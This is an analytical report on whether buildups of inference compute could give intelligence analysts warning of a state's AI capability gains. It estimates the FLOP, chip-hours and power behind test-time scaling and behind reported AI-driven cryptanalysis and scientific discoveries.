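# Whether a Buildup of Inference Compute Reveals AI Capability Gains from Test-Time Scaling

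## Training runs, inference and strategic warning

A large language model requires computation first for training and then for inference. A training run is a long calculation, usually on many tightly linked chips, that sets the model's weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Inference is running the finished model to produce text or code, which leaves the weights unchanged. For years developers made models more capable mainly by making training runs bigger. They can also make a model more capable by using more computing power, or compute, each time it runs, which researchers call test-time scaling.

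This second route poses a problem for intelligence services that want early notice of a foreign state's progress in AI, because a state that gained ability through inference would buy and run much the same equipment as any company that serves a chatbot. Whether analysts could tell the two apart depends on how models use chips and electricity, and on what counts as a warning.

### What a token costs

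Language models read and write text in tokens. *Why We Need More Compute for Inference* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word answer takes roughly 1,000 tokens. The compute used for each token is usually measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

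Inference uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about 4 more FLOP. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, three times as many as inference.

Many current models use only some of their weights for any one token. The chip designer Reiner Pope, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, gave the example of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with about 700 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active at a time. Only the active ones count toward the arithmetic. Hence the first of two conversions that recur below:

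FLOP per token at inference ≈ 2 × active parameters

A model with 30 billion active parameters therefore needs about 6×10^10 FLOP per token, and a million tokens take about 6×10^16.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in parallel and store intermediate results in a cache so later steps don't repeat the work. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. The research group Epoch AI modeled both phases for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, while decode spends most of its time moving data. Each decode step fetches about 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, whether it serves one user or hundreds.

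Operators therefore process many requests together, as a batch, so that one fetch serves them all. In Epoch AI's example with 8,000-token prompts, bigger batches kept raising output until a rack served about 870 users at once. A state program could get the same efficiency without customers by filling its batches with thousands of parallel attempts at its own problems.

The conversion gives a lower bound when prompts are long, because it leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to all the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of two recent Nvidia systems, as of late 2025, could generate 20 billion tokens a second in answer to 8,000-token prompts. For 128,000-token prompts, which are sixteen times as long, the estimate was 500 million, a fortyfold drop.

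### Why ability depends on the budget

An inference budget is the compute, tokens or money allowed for one task. Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model answers a question in 1,000 tokens, which takes 6×10^13 FLOP. Now suppose a user runs the same model as an agent, a system that prompts the model repeatedly to plan, act and check its work, and lets it use 100 million tokens. This takes 6×10^18 FLOP, 100,000 times as much, with the same weights. A test score from the first setup may badly understate what the second can do, so a claim about the model's capability is incomplete unless it specifies the inference budget.

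Developers can also trade training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* assumes that a laboratory can shift compute between the two and keep performance the same, and concludes that it should then allocate comparable amounts to each. That conclusion depends mostly on the assumption, and the exchange surely works better for some tasks than for others. Where the assumption holds, a state that cannot carry out the largest training run can make up part of the difference by using more compute at inference.

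Training takes far more compute than a single inference task, though. Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI gives as the order of magnitude for modern models, takes 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.8×10^24 FLOP. The 100-million-token task, a generous budget for one hard problem, uses 1/300,000 of that. A program that attacks hundreds of thousands of such problems would use about as much compute as the training run.

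### From chips to megawatts

Data centers hold many kinds of chip, so analysts express their capacity in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that was long the standard for AI work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* computes this number by dividing a site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by 1.979×10^15 FLOP/s, the peak speed of one H100. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic with training in mind. Memory speed matters more for decode, so two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ considerably in how many tokens they produce.

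The second conversion, from Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how inspectors might enforce international AI agreements, is that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw roughly 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt each. Other estimates are both higher and lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. The formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 for the rest of the server and then by a factor for cooling and other overhead; with the H100's rating of 700 watts and an overhead of 1.14, it gives about 1.45 kilowatts per chip. Newer chips do more work per watt, which lowers the power needed per H100-equivalent. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the whole stock needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts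 each. One kilowatt is a fair round number, but an analyst who uses it to estimate chip counts from power draw could be wrong by about 40% in either direction.

Together, these conversions link a site's power to its maximum token output. A 10-megawatt site with ten thousand H100-equivalents has a peak speed of about 2×10^19 FLOP/s. At 6×10^10 FLOP per token, it could generate at most about 330 million tokens a second with the example model. Actual throughput is lower, often much lower during decode.

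### What counts as warning

The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 led American intelligence officers to treat warning as a discipline of its own. Davis (2002), in a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, defined strategic warning as perceiving important changes in the level or character of a threat in a timely way and communicating them effectively to the officials who must reconsider how ready they are. Tactical warning is narrower and concerns the time, place and method of a particular attack (Ikani, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). A warning that a rival's AI systems had become much better at finding software vulnerabilities would be strategic, even if nobody could say when or against whom the rival would use them.

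New technology has caused this kind of surprise before. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Riekhof and Lin, 2026) cites the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, which came at least five years earlier than the United States had estimated. It also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models undercut the belief in Washington that China could not produce competitive AI at scale.

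Warning analysts work from indicators, which are things they can observe and have agreed in advance to treat as evidence of a coming threat. A call-up of reservists is a classic example. An indicator means little without a baseline, and Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, notes that the US Defense Warning Network's handbook calls for a "statement of normalcy" when analysts develop an indicator. For a country whose companies add data centers every month, that baseline keeps changing.

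The best indicators rest on a signature, a pattern that one activity produces and its likely alternatives do not. In an example from Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs the kind of cooling towers that usually serve far larger buildings. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so towers beside a small building stand out. They are a signature of computing rather than, say, warehousing, but they look the same whether the chips are training a model or serving one, and regardless of who is paying for the work.

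Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm a warning system. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a test for detecting training from a facility's power draw. On simulated data, with an operator who made no effort to hide, the test caught at least 96% of training runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a site doing only inference would set off about three false alarms a day, since a day has 288 five-minute windows. For a full day of observation, the paper uses a much stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole day. An analyst watching 1,000 inference sites would still see about one false alarm a day. If hidden training runs occurred twice a year, nearly every alarm would be false.

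According to Davis, analysts who wait for hard evidence tend to warn too late, while those who warn without it lose credibility and are accused of "crying wolf". Analysts also cannot expect a sign that settles the matter. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a group of American officers who argued for more than 90 minutes over what an unambiguous indicator of war would be, each rejecting the others' definitions.

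Much of the difficulty lies in inferring a state's activity and intent from its capacity. Capacity is what the state could do with its chips and power, activity is what the chips are doing now, and intent is the purpose behind that activity. Outsiders see capacity best. Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, so even the size of the load is uncertain from the building alone. It also concedes that after a perfect analysis of a site, it may still not know who uses the site or how much of it they use. Intent is even harder to determine. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, as Riekhof and Lin recount, American analysts detected the Communist buildup but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. In 2002 they made the opposite mistake with Iraq, taking its past conduct and its obstruction of inspectors as signs of continuing weapons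 programs. American forces found no such programs after the invasion.

### Why analysts looked to training runs first

Focusing on training runs seemed to solve several of these difficulties. Kimpson and colleagues assume that AI agreements will have to regulate them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for such agreements. Four of the proposals set numerical limits, and all four include a limit on training FLOP.

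The most obvious reason is size. Epoch AI projected in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that within two years the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That is 2.5 gigawatts by the conversion above, though newer chips would need less. Such runs also last long enough that an analyst who misses the first week has many more chances to detect them. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the strictest limit in two of the proposals, would take 100,000 H100-equivalents 58 days at peak speed, or about five months at 40% of peak.

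Large training runs are also physically concentrated. In an ordinary large run, the chips exchange results about once a second, and none can continue until the slowest has finished. Operators therefore place the chips close together and connect them with fast links. Newer methods that need less communication are loosening this constraint, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to make limits on compute harder to enforce.

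Few organizations can pay for the largest training runs, so there are few of them. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. A training run also comes before the model it produces, so anyone who detects one gains weeks or months to prepare.

Inference shares few of these traits. Separate copies of a model can work on separate tasks without exchanging data, even in different buildings, and a burst of work can finish in hours. Millions of people trigger inference every day. A warning system built around training runs would cover only one path to a dangerous ability and miss another. A US commission on ballistic missiles criticized a similar mistake in 1998, when it faulted analysts for relying too heavily on the Soviet model of weapons development. According to Davis's summary, the commission worried that a rival might buy or steal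 the technology and deploy missiles without the elaborate testing that analysts were waiting to detect.

The question about test-time scaling has two parts, and the evidence for them differs. The first is whether a state's new data centers and chip purchases reveal a gain in what its AI can do, or whether commercial growth would look the same. The second is whether outsiders could see a state putting its existing capacity to a different use. For example, a state could take 10,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of a 100-megawatt site, away from paying customers and use them on its own problems without buying or building anything. At a tenth of peak speed, those chips would process nearly 3 trillion tokens a day with the example model, enough for about 28,000 tasks at 100 million tokens each.

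## How extra inference compute raises capability

A model with 100 million tokens to use on one task can write a very long chain of reasoning, make thousands of separate attempts, search through partial solutions, or work for hours as an agent. These methods stop helping at different amounts of compute, but all of them work best when something outside the model can check the answer. For example, an attack on a computer network can be checked by whether the attacker gets in, while a forecast of a rival's diplomacy can't be checked until the outcome is known.

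### Longer reasoning

The simplest way to use more compute on a question is to let the model write more before it answers. It can then break the problem into steps, find a mistake and start again. A chain of reasoning ten times as long takes about ten times as much compute, and somewhat more once attention to the earlier text makes up a significant share of the total.

OpenAI made this method prominent in September 2024 with o1. It had used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to favor outputs that score well, to make o1 better at long reasoning. The announcement included two charts of accuracy on a hard mathematics exam, both reproduced in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). Accuracy rose with the compute spent on reinforcement learning in the first chart, and with the compute the finished model used on each question in the second. The compute axes were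 logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy took several times as much compute as the one before.

The gains from extra inference compute eventually stop. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, plotted benchmark scores against the number of tokens used and found that scores leveled off in every half-year period of model releases. The number of tokens models can use before scores level off has generally grown over time, but in most periods the runs with the most tokens did not get the best scores.

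Extra inference compute probably helps less on some tasks partly because more thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to 10 million tokens each on a set of medical questions that evaluators usually run with about 16,000, and scores barely moved. Missing knowledge may explain this, though they also suspect the grading and their own test setup.

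### Repeated attempts

An operator can also run the same model on the same problem many times and keep the best result. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. Compute grows in proportion to the number of attempts, which can all run at once on separate chips.

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and k the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k, and therefore:

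chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, after ten attempts, 63% after 100, and 95% after 300. For any small p, it takes about 1/p attempts to reach 63%, so a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 tries needs about 10,000 attempts to reach that level. The average compute needed for a success is the compute for one attempt divided by p.

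Under the formula, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right, but the operator still has to find the right one. Picking one of the hundred answers at random gives a correct answer 1% of the time, the same as a single attempt. The operator can use a checker, but harder problems require a more accurate one. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. However many attempts the model makes, about half of the accepted answers are wrong when p = 1%, and 99% are wrong when p = 0.01%.

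Without a checker, the operator can take the most common answer. This works if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. If it gives the correct answer 20% of the time and one wrong answer 30% of the time, extra samples only make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

In a 2024 study quoted in a review of capability metrics by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of samples grew 10,000-fold. Without an automatic checker to identify correct answers, however, the two usual ways of picking an answer that they tried, majority voting and reward models (models trained to rate answers), stopped improving after several hundred samples.

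Correlated errors also shrink the gain. If a model averages 1% on a set of problems because it has a 1% chance on each, a hundred attempts solve 63% of them. But it could have the same average by solving one problem in fifty half of the time and the rest never. Then a hundred attempts solve only 2%, because each new attempt fails on the other 98% in the same way. Real sets of problems fall in between, and applying the formula to an average score gives too high an estimate whenever p varies from problem to problem.

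AlphaCode, an early program-writing system from DeepMind, shows how large the error can be. According to a study that METR cites, it solved close to 0% of its problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. If every problem had been equally hard, solving 15% with 1,000 retries would imply a success rate p of about 0.016% per try, and AlphaCode would have solved practically every problem with a million.

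Newer models get stuck in the same way. McFadyen and colleagues tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. In one version of the test, models received feedback on whether each submission was right and could try again. Even so, 46% of runs ended because the model had submitted essentially the same wrong answer at least three times in a row, while only 4% ran out of tokens. Feedback still helped. Resubmitting raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 points without it. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, feedback made little difference, perhaps because models could run code and test their own work.

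### Search guided by a scorer

Separate attempts waste compute when they go wrong early and continue to the end. Guided search avoids this by scoring partial solutions and extending only the promising ones. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half of the time. A complete attempt has a 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance of success, so the model generates about 10,000 steps on average for each correct proof. With a scorer that can identify a correct step, the model needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 tries for the whole proof.

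That saving depends on the scorer. If it lets a wrong step through one time in ten, the whole ten-step proof comes out right only 35% of the time (0.9^10). A larger search can even make results worse, because it produces more wrong answers that the scorer accepts. Running the scorer also takes compute, only a little for a program that runs a test but a lot for a second large model.

Using extra inference compute to raise capability is older than language models. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used a network that took in a board position and estimated the likely moves and the chance of winning. As Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains, a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and AlphaGo Zero played much better with this search than with the network alone. Go is an ideal case for this method because its rules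 determine who has won.

Few open problems come with such a scorer, but people can sometimes build one. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps those that score better. In November 2025, four mathematicians analyzed its performance on 67 optimization problems and found that it had improved on the known results in some cases, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. People first had to define a numerical score for each problem. The method doesn't suit conceptual questions that lack such a score.

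### Agents and agent teams

An agent works in a long series of turns, and the model processes the whole history again at each turn, so the total token count grows much faster than the text the agent writes. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model has processed about 5 million tokens after 100 turns, though the history is only 100,000 tokens long. Because of caching, multiplying the total tokens by 2 × active parameters can overstate the agent's compute considerably.

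The history can also become too long for a model to read at once. McFadyen and colleagues had the model replace earlier turns with a summary whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. A summary can leave out details that matter later. An agent that makes a serious mistake early may also use the rest of its budget on an approach that can't succeed.

Long tasks also take more tokens because they contain more work. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time the task would take a skilled person. In software and cybersecurity, a one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions. The Last Ones, a network attack simulated by AISI, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30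 million tokens. A small budget can prevent a model from completing such a task, whatever its ability.

Using a team of agents multiplies the compute by the number of agents. If the agents make separate attempts at a task, the formula for repeated attempts applies. If they divide one task, they mainly save time. That saving is limited by the work that has to happen in sequence. If this is a fifth of the total, even an unlimited team can finish at most five times as fast. Agents also use extra tokens reading what the others have done. A team could still be well worth it for a state in a hurry, since it would do in a day the computing that a single agent would spread over several days.

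### What larger budgets achieved in 2026

The clearest measurements come from cybersecurity. AISI estimated the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. The same increase in tokens raised it from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models. Task length grew six- or sevenfold with twenty times the tokens, so each doubling took about three times as many tokens.

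The success rate rises more slowly. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts and colleagues tested models on simulated networks, where an attack takes many linked steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

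In mathematics and software, the gains from extra compute depend on the starting budget. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, comparing the top of each test's usual budget range with a much larger budget. They also compared one long run with ten shorter ones totaling the same number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if any of them was right.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Score at larger budget, one long run | Score at larger budget, ten short runs |
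|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |

The usual budgets in the software rows were already large, which helps explain why those results look discouraging. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%. The mathematics figure is less certain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

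The last two columns show that ten separate attempts help a lot on exam questions, which take a short answer, but add little in mathematics and software, where each run needs millions of tokens to make progress. The newest models gained least from splitting the budget across attempts, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with a single long run.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) then measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute. Even with the largest budget, the model succeeded only about half of the time, according to Understanding AI's reading of the chart. That rate would hardly limit a mathematician who can reliably check proofs, since at least one of five independent runs would succeed about 97%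 of the time.

Other evidence suggests that heavy spending is seldom worthwhile. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. If so, there would be few tasks that agents could do only with a very large budget. Ord points to a chart that METR published for OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from August 2025. In the chart, the length of task each model could handle stopped growing as spending rose, while people kept completing longer tasks for more money. METR (2026) has since proposed measuring the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents.

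Part of the disagreement comes from when the models were released. AISI found that many earlier models stopped making progress early, but that models released since November 2025 could make productive use of inference budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed. The kind of task also matters. AISI's cyber tasks have a clear test of success, and AISI cautions that METR's results suggest the same growth may not hold for all software work. A strategic program would presumably choose problems with a clear test of success where it could.

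### Trading training compute for inference compute

Extra training and extra inference both raise scores, so researchers have tried to work out how much of one can replace the other. Jones (2021) did this with board games. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Snell and colleagues (2024) found that a small language model could beat a larger one on difficult reasoning tasks if it used its inference compute well, but the gains depend on the task and on the method of search or checking.

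Ord draws on a 2023 Epoch AI analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson for an approximate exchange rate. Ten times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute, where pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training. Forethought gives a rule of thumb from the same line of work, counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

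effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes roughly 27 times as much inference compute, an increase of about 1.4 (1/0.7) orders of magnitude.

Ruiloba Portilla checked the rate against scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. To reach 70%, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would match the rule closely, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because models with less training tend to be smaller and need fewer FLOP per token. If the less-trained models had a third of the active parameters,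 using 14 times the tokens would take about five times the compute. Offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute would then take much less inference compute than the rule implies.

The rule cannot hold indefinitely. Forethought uses it to suggest that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might, with 10,000 times the inference, match one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla's data make that doubtful, because scores leveled off well before such multiples and models with more training did better at every token budget. The rate at which inference compute can substitute for training compute also varies by task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service tasks.

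For a state, the number of problems matters as much as the rate at which inference compute can replace training compute. A developer uses training compute once but extra inference compute on every task. Suppose a laboratory replaces a training run of 1.8×10^25 FLOP with one a tenth the size, saving about 1.6×10^25 FLOP, and then uses 25 times as much inference on each task. If a task would otherwise take a million tokens, or 6×10^16 FLOP with the example model, the laboratory uses less compute overall until it has done about 11 million tasks. A government with a few thousand important problems never reaches that number, so it has a much stronger reason to make the trade than a company that serves the public, which passes it quickly.

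Ruiloba Portilla also cites an estimate that an ordinary model would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale on three benchmarks. All three consist of science or mathematics questions with answers that are easy to check, so the estimate may well be too high for other work. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that tasks with less checkable answers may not have seen the same acceleration. The tenfold gain also combines the effect of training a model to reason with the effect of its longer answers, so adding the 0.7 rule on top would count the longer answers twice.

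### Three sources of a jump in ability

A state could make its AI noticeably better at hard problems without a new training run by using more tokens with a known method, finding a better method, or reducing the compute each token takes. Only the first needs more compute per problem. AISI's cyber results are an example of the first, since the same models handled much longer tasks when they had 20 times as many tokens. Even then, total compute need not rise, because a program can use 20 times as many tokens per problem and work on a twentieth as many problems.

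Better methods, such as summarizing an agent's history to keep it short or using a scorer to stop bad attempts early, can improve results with the same compute or less. Human insight can do the same. Understanding AI reported that, after OpenAI's announcement about Erdős's conjecture, a University of Michigan researcher found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 also disproved it when given a small hint.

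Newly trained models often bring better methods with them, so the two are hard to separate. Anthropic said its Opus 5 model reached similar performance to its predecessor with 26% fewer compute steps, The Decoder reported. A new model can also succeed where an older one fails. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's most difficult simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) estimates that the compute for the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $50. The simulation had no defenders, and a setup error gave that model a head start, but the low price shows that a large jump in ability can come without a large inference bill.

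Tokens become cheaper through smaller models, better software and newer chips. Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. He finds that the cost of running a standard group of tests falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though a different averaging method that leaves out one outlying series gives 27. A state that keeps its old chips still benefits from smaller models and better software, but not from the savings newer chips bring. The 10,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example could handle about 28,000 tasks a day at 100 million tokens each. If a model with 3 billion active parameters matched the one with 30 billion, the same chips could handle about 280,000 such tasks a day, or give each of the original 28,000 a billion tokens, without drawing more power.

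The three sources also affect one another. Until late 2025, giving most models 50 million tokens for a cyber task would have wasted much of the money. Spending more became worthwhile once models could make use of that many tokens. A better method may therefore lead a state to buy more compute, even if the method itself doesn't require it.

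## How much compute strategically important tasks use

The useful measure of compute for a one-off project is total chip-hours. A state trying to break a particular cipher, for example, can use many chips for a few days or a few chips for months, and the chips are free again when it finishes. For a sustained program, the useful measure is the number of chips in constant use, which also determines the power draw. A state that wants to read everything it intercepts gets new material every day and needs enough chips to keep up.

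AI companies have disclosed the cost, duration or token count of several projects that would interest a government, but rarely the number of chips used. Estimates of chip use therefore have to start from cost or token count, and the two methods can produce very different results.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, and is designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Several agents worked together, reading published research and running computations,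 with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography. Finding and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 at API prices, the rates outside customers pay to use the model.

If an hour on an H100 costs $2 and the whole $100,000 went on chips, it bought 50,000 chip-hours, or about 830 chips for 60 hours. At 1 kilowatt each, they would draw less than 1 megawatt. The real number of chips is probably lower, because API prices normally also cover staff and profit. It could be higher if Anthropic pays less than $2 an hour. At $1 an hour, the same money would pay for about 1,700 chips, which would draw 1.7 megawatts.

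An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for language models, is about 10^15 FLOP/s, half its 8-bit speed. An H100 running at 30% of that peak would perform about 5×10^22 FLOP in 50,000 chip-hours. A training run of 5×10^26 FLOP would take ten thousand times as much compute.

A state that could wait longer could do the same work on 100 chips in three weeks, drawing 0.1 megawatts. Speeding up a project is harder, because some steps have to wait for others.

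Anthropic also reported an attack on a version of AES, a widely used cipher, weakened to 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. It cost about as much as the HAWK attack, but this time Anthropic gave a token count, one billion output tokens over roughly a week. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, which is a guess, each token takes 2×10^11 FLOP and a billion take 2×10^20. Decode uses chips inefficiently. If they run at 10% of peak, or 10^14 FLOP/s, writing the tokens would take about 560 chip-hours, a ninetieth of the number the price implies.

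Prompt reading probably explains part of the gap. Over 100 turns, an agent that rereads its whole history processes about 50 tokens for each one it adds. Prefill uses chips more efficiently than decode. At an assumed 40% of peak, reading would add about 7,000 chip-hours without caching, or 700 if the cache covered 90% of the text. The rest of the gap could be profit, idle chips or a model larger than assumed. A state with its own chips could perhaps complete such a project with a few thousand chip-hours, and 50,000 is a cautious upper estimate.

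These figures assume a model as good as Mythos Preview. By Forethought's rule for trading training compute against inference compute, a model with a tenth of the training compute would need about 27 times as much inference, which raises the upper figure to 1.35 million chip-hours. Finishing in 60 hours would take 22,500 chips, while finishing in 60 days would take about 940. The weaker model might also stop making progress before it found the attack, in which case running it longer wouldn't help.

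The $100,000 figure excludes work on ciphers that resist attack. Anthropic later tried other ciphers, and on three of them Claude found only improvements of less than tenfold. A government that ran 100 projects of this size in a year, most of them failures, would use 5 million chip-hours, or an average of 570 chips running at any time. It might run short of cryptographers to check the results before it ran short of chips. Claude found the AES attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in the field, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

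Using an attack can take far less compute than finding it. Claude also broke a version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, that had 13 rounds instead of the normal 24. That attack recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. A state that made a similar discovery about a cipher in real use could exploit it for years without a data center.

### A DNA search and thousands of mathematics problems

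In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system sits beside a run of repeats resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), the team gave the agents one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input, used 215.6 million tokens across 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to review.

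That averages about 227,000 tokens per session, a modest amount. Generating all the tokens with the 100-billion-parameter model would take 120 chip-hours, or six chips running for the length of the search. At the AES attack's average cost of $100 per million output tokens, the search would have cost about $22,000. That would buy 11,000 chip-hours, or 500 chips drawing half a megawatt for the length of the search. Neither estimate includes the ordinary computing needed to search the database. It is also unclear from the published figures how large the model is and whether the total includes tokens that the agents read. If it does, the cost estimate is too high.

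The search may also have had more human help than these numbers reflect. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the company's scientists with only high-level direction. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called the result essentially the same as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre also suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic implied. Good guidance can replace a lot of blind searching, so a state without it might need more tokens to get as far.

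Scientific software can need more chips than the language model that runs it. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a test of whether Claude could design proteins that bind to chosen targets. Anthropic allowed up to 12,500 H100-hours over 48 hours for specialized design tools, an average of up to 260 chips, in addition to whatever Claude itself used.

OpenAI's mathematics project was much larger. In October 2026 the company released 722 papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that they covered 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reported that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took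 the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot that works longer on each question.

OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of tokens or chips used in those three hours, or their cost in dollars. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* quotes an earlier OpenAI figure of $2,000 for new results on ten longstanding problems. If that is the total, each result cost $200, which is within the estimated range.

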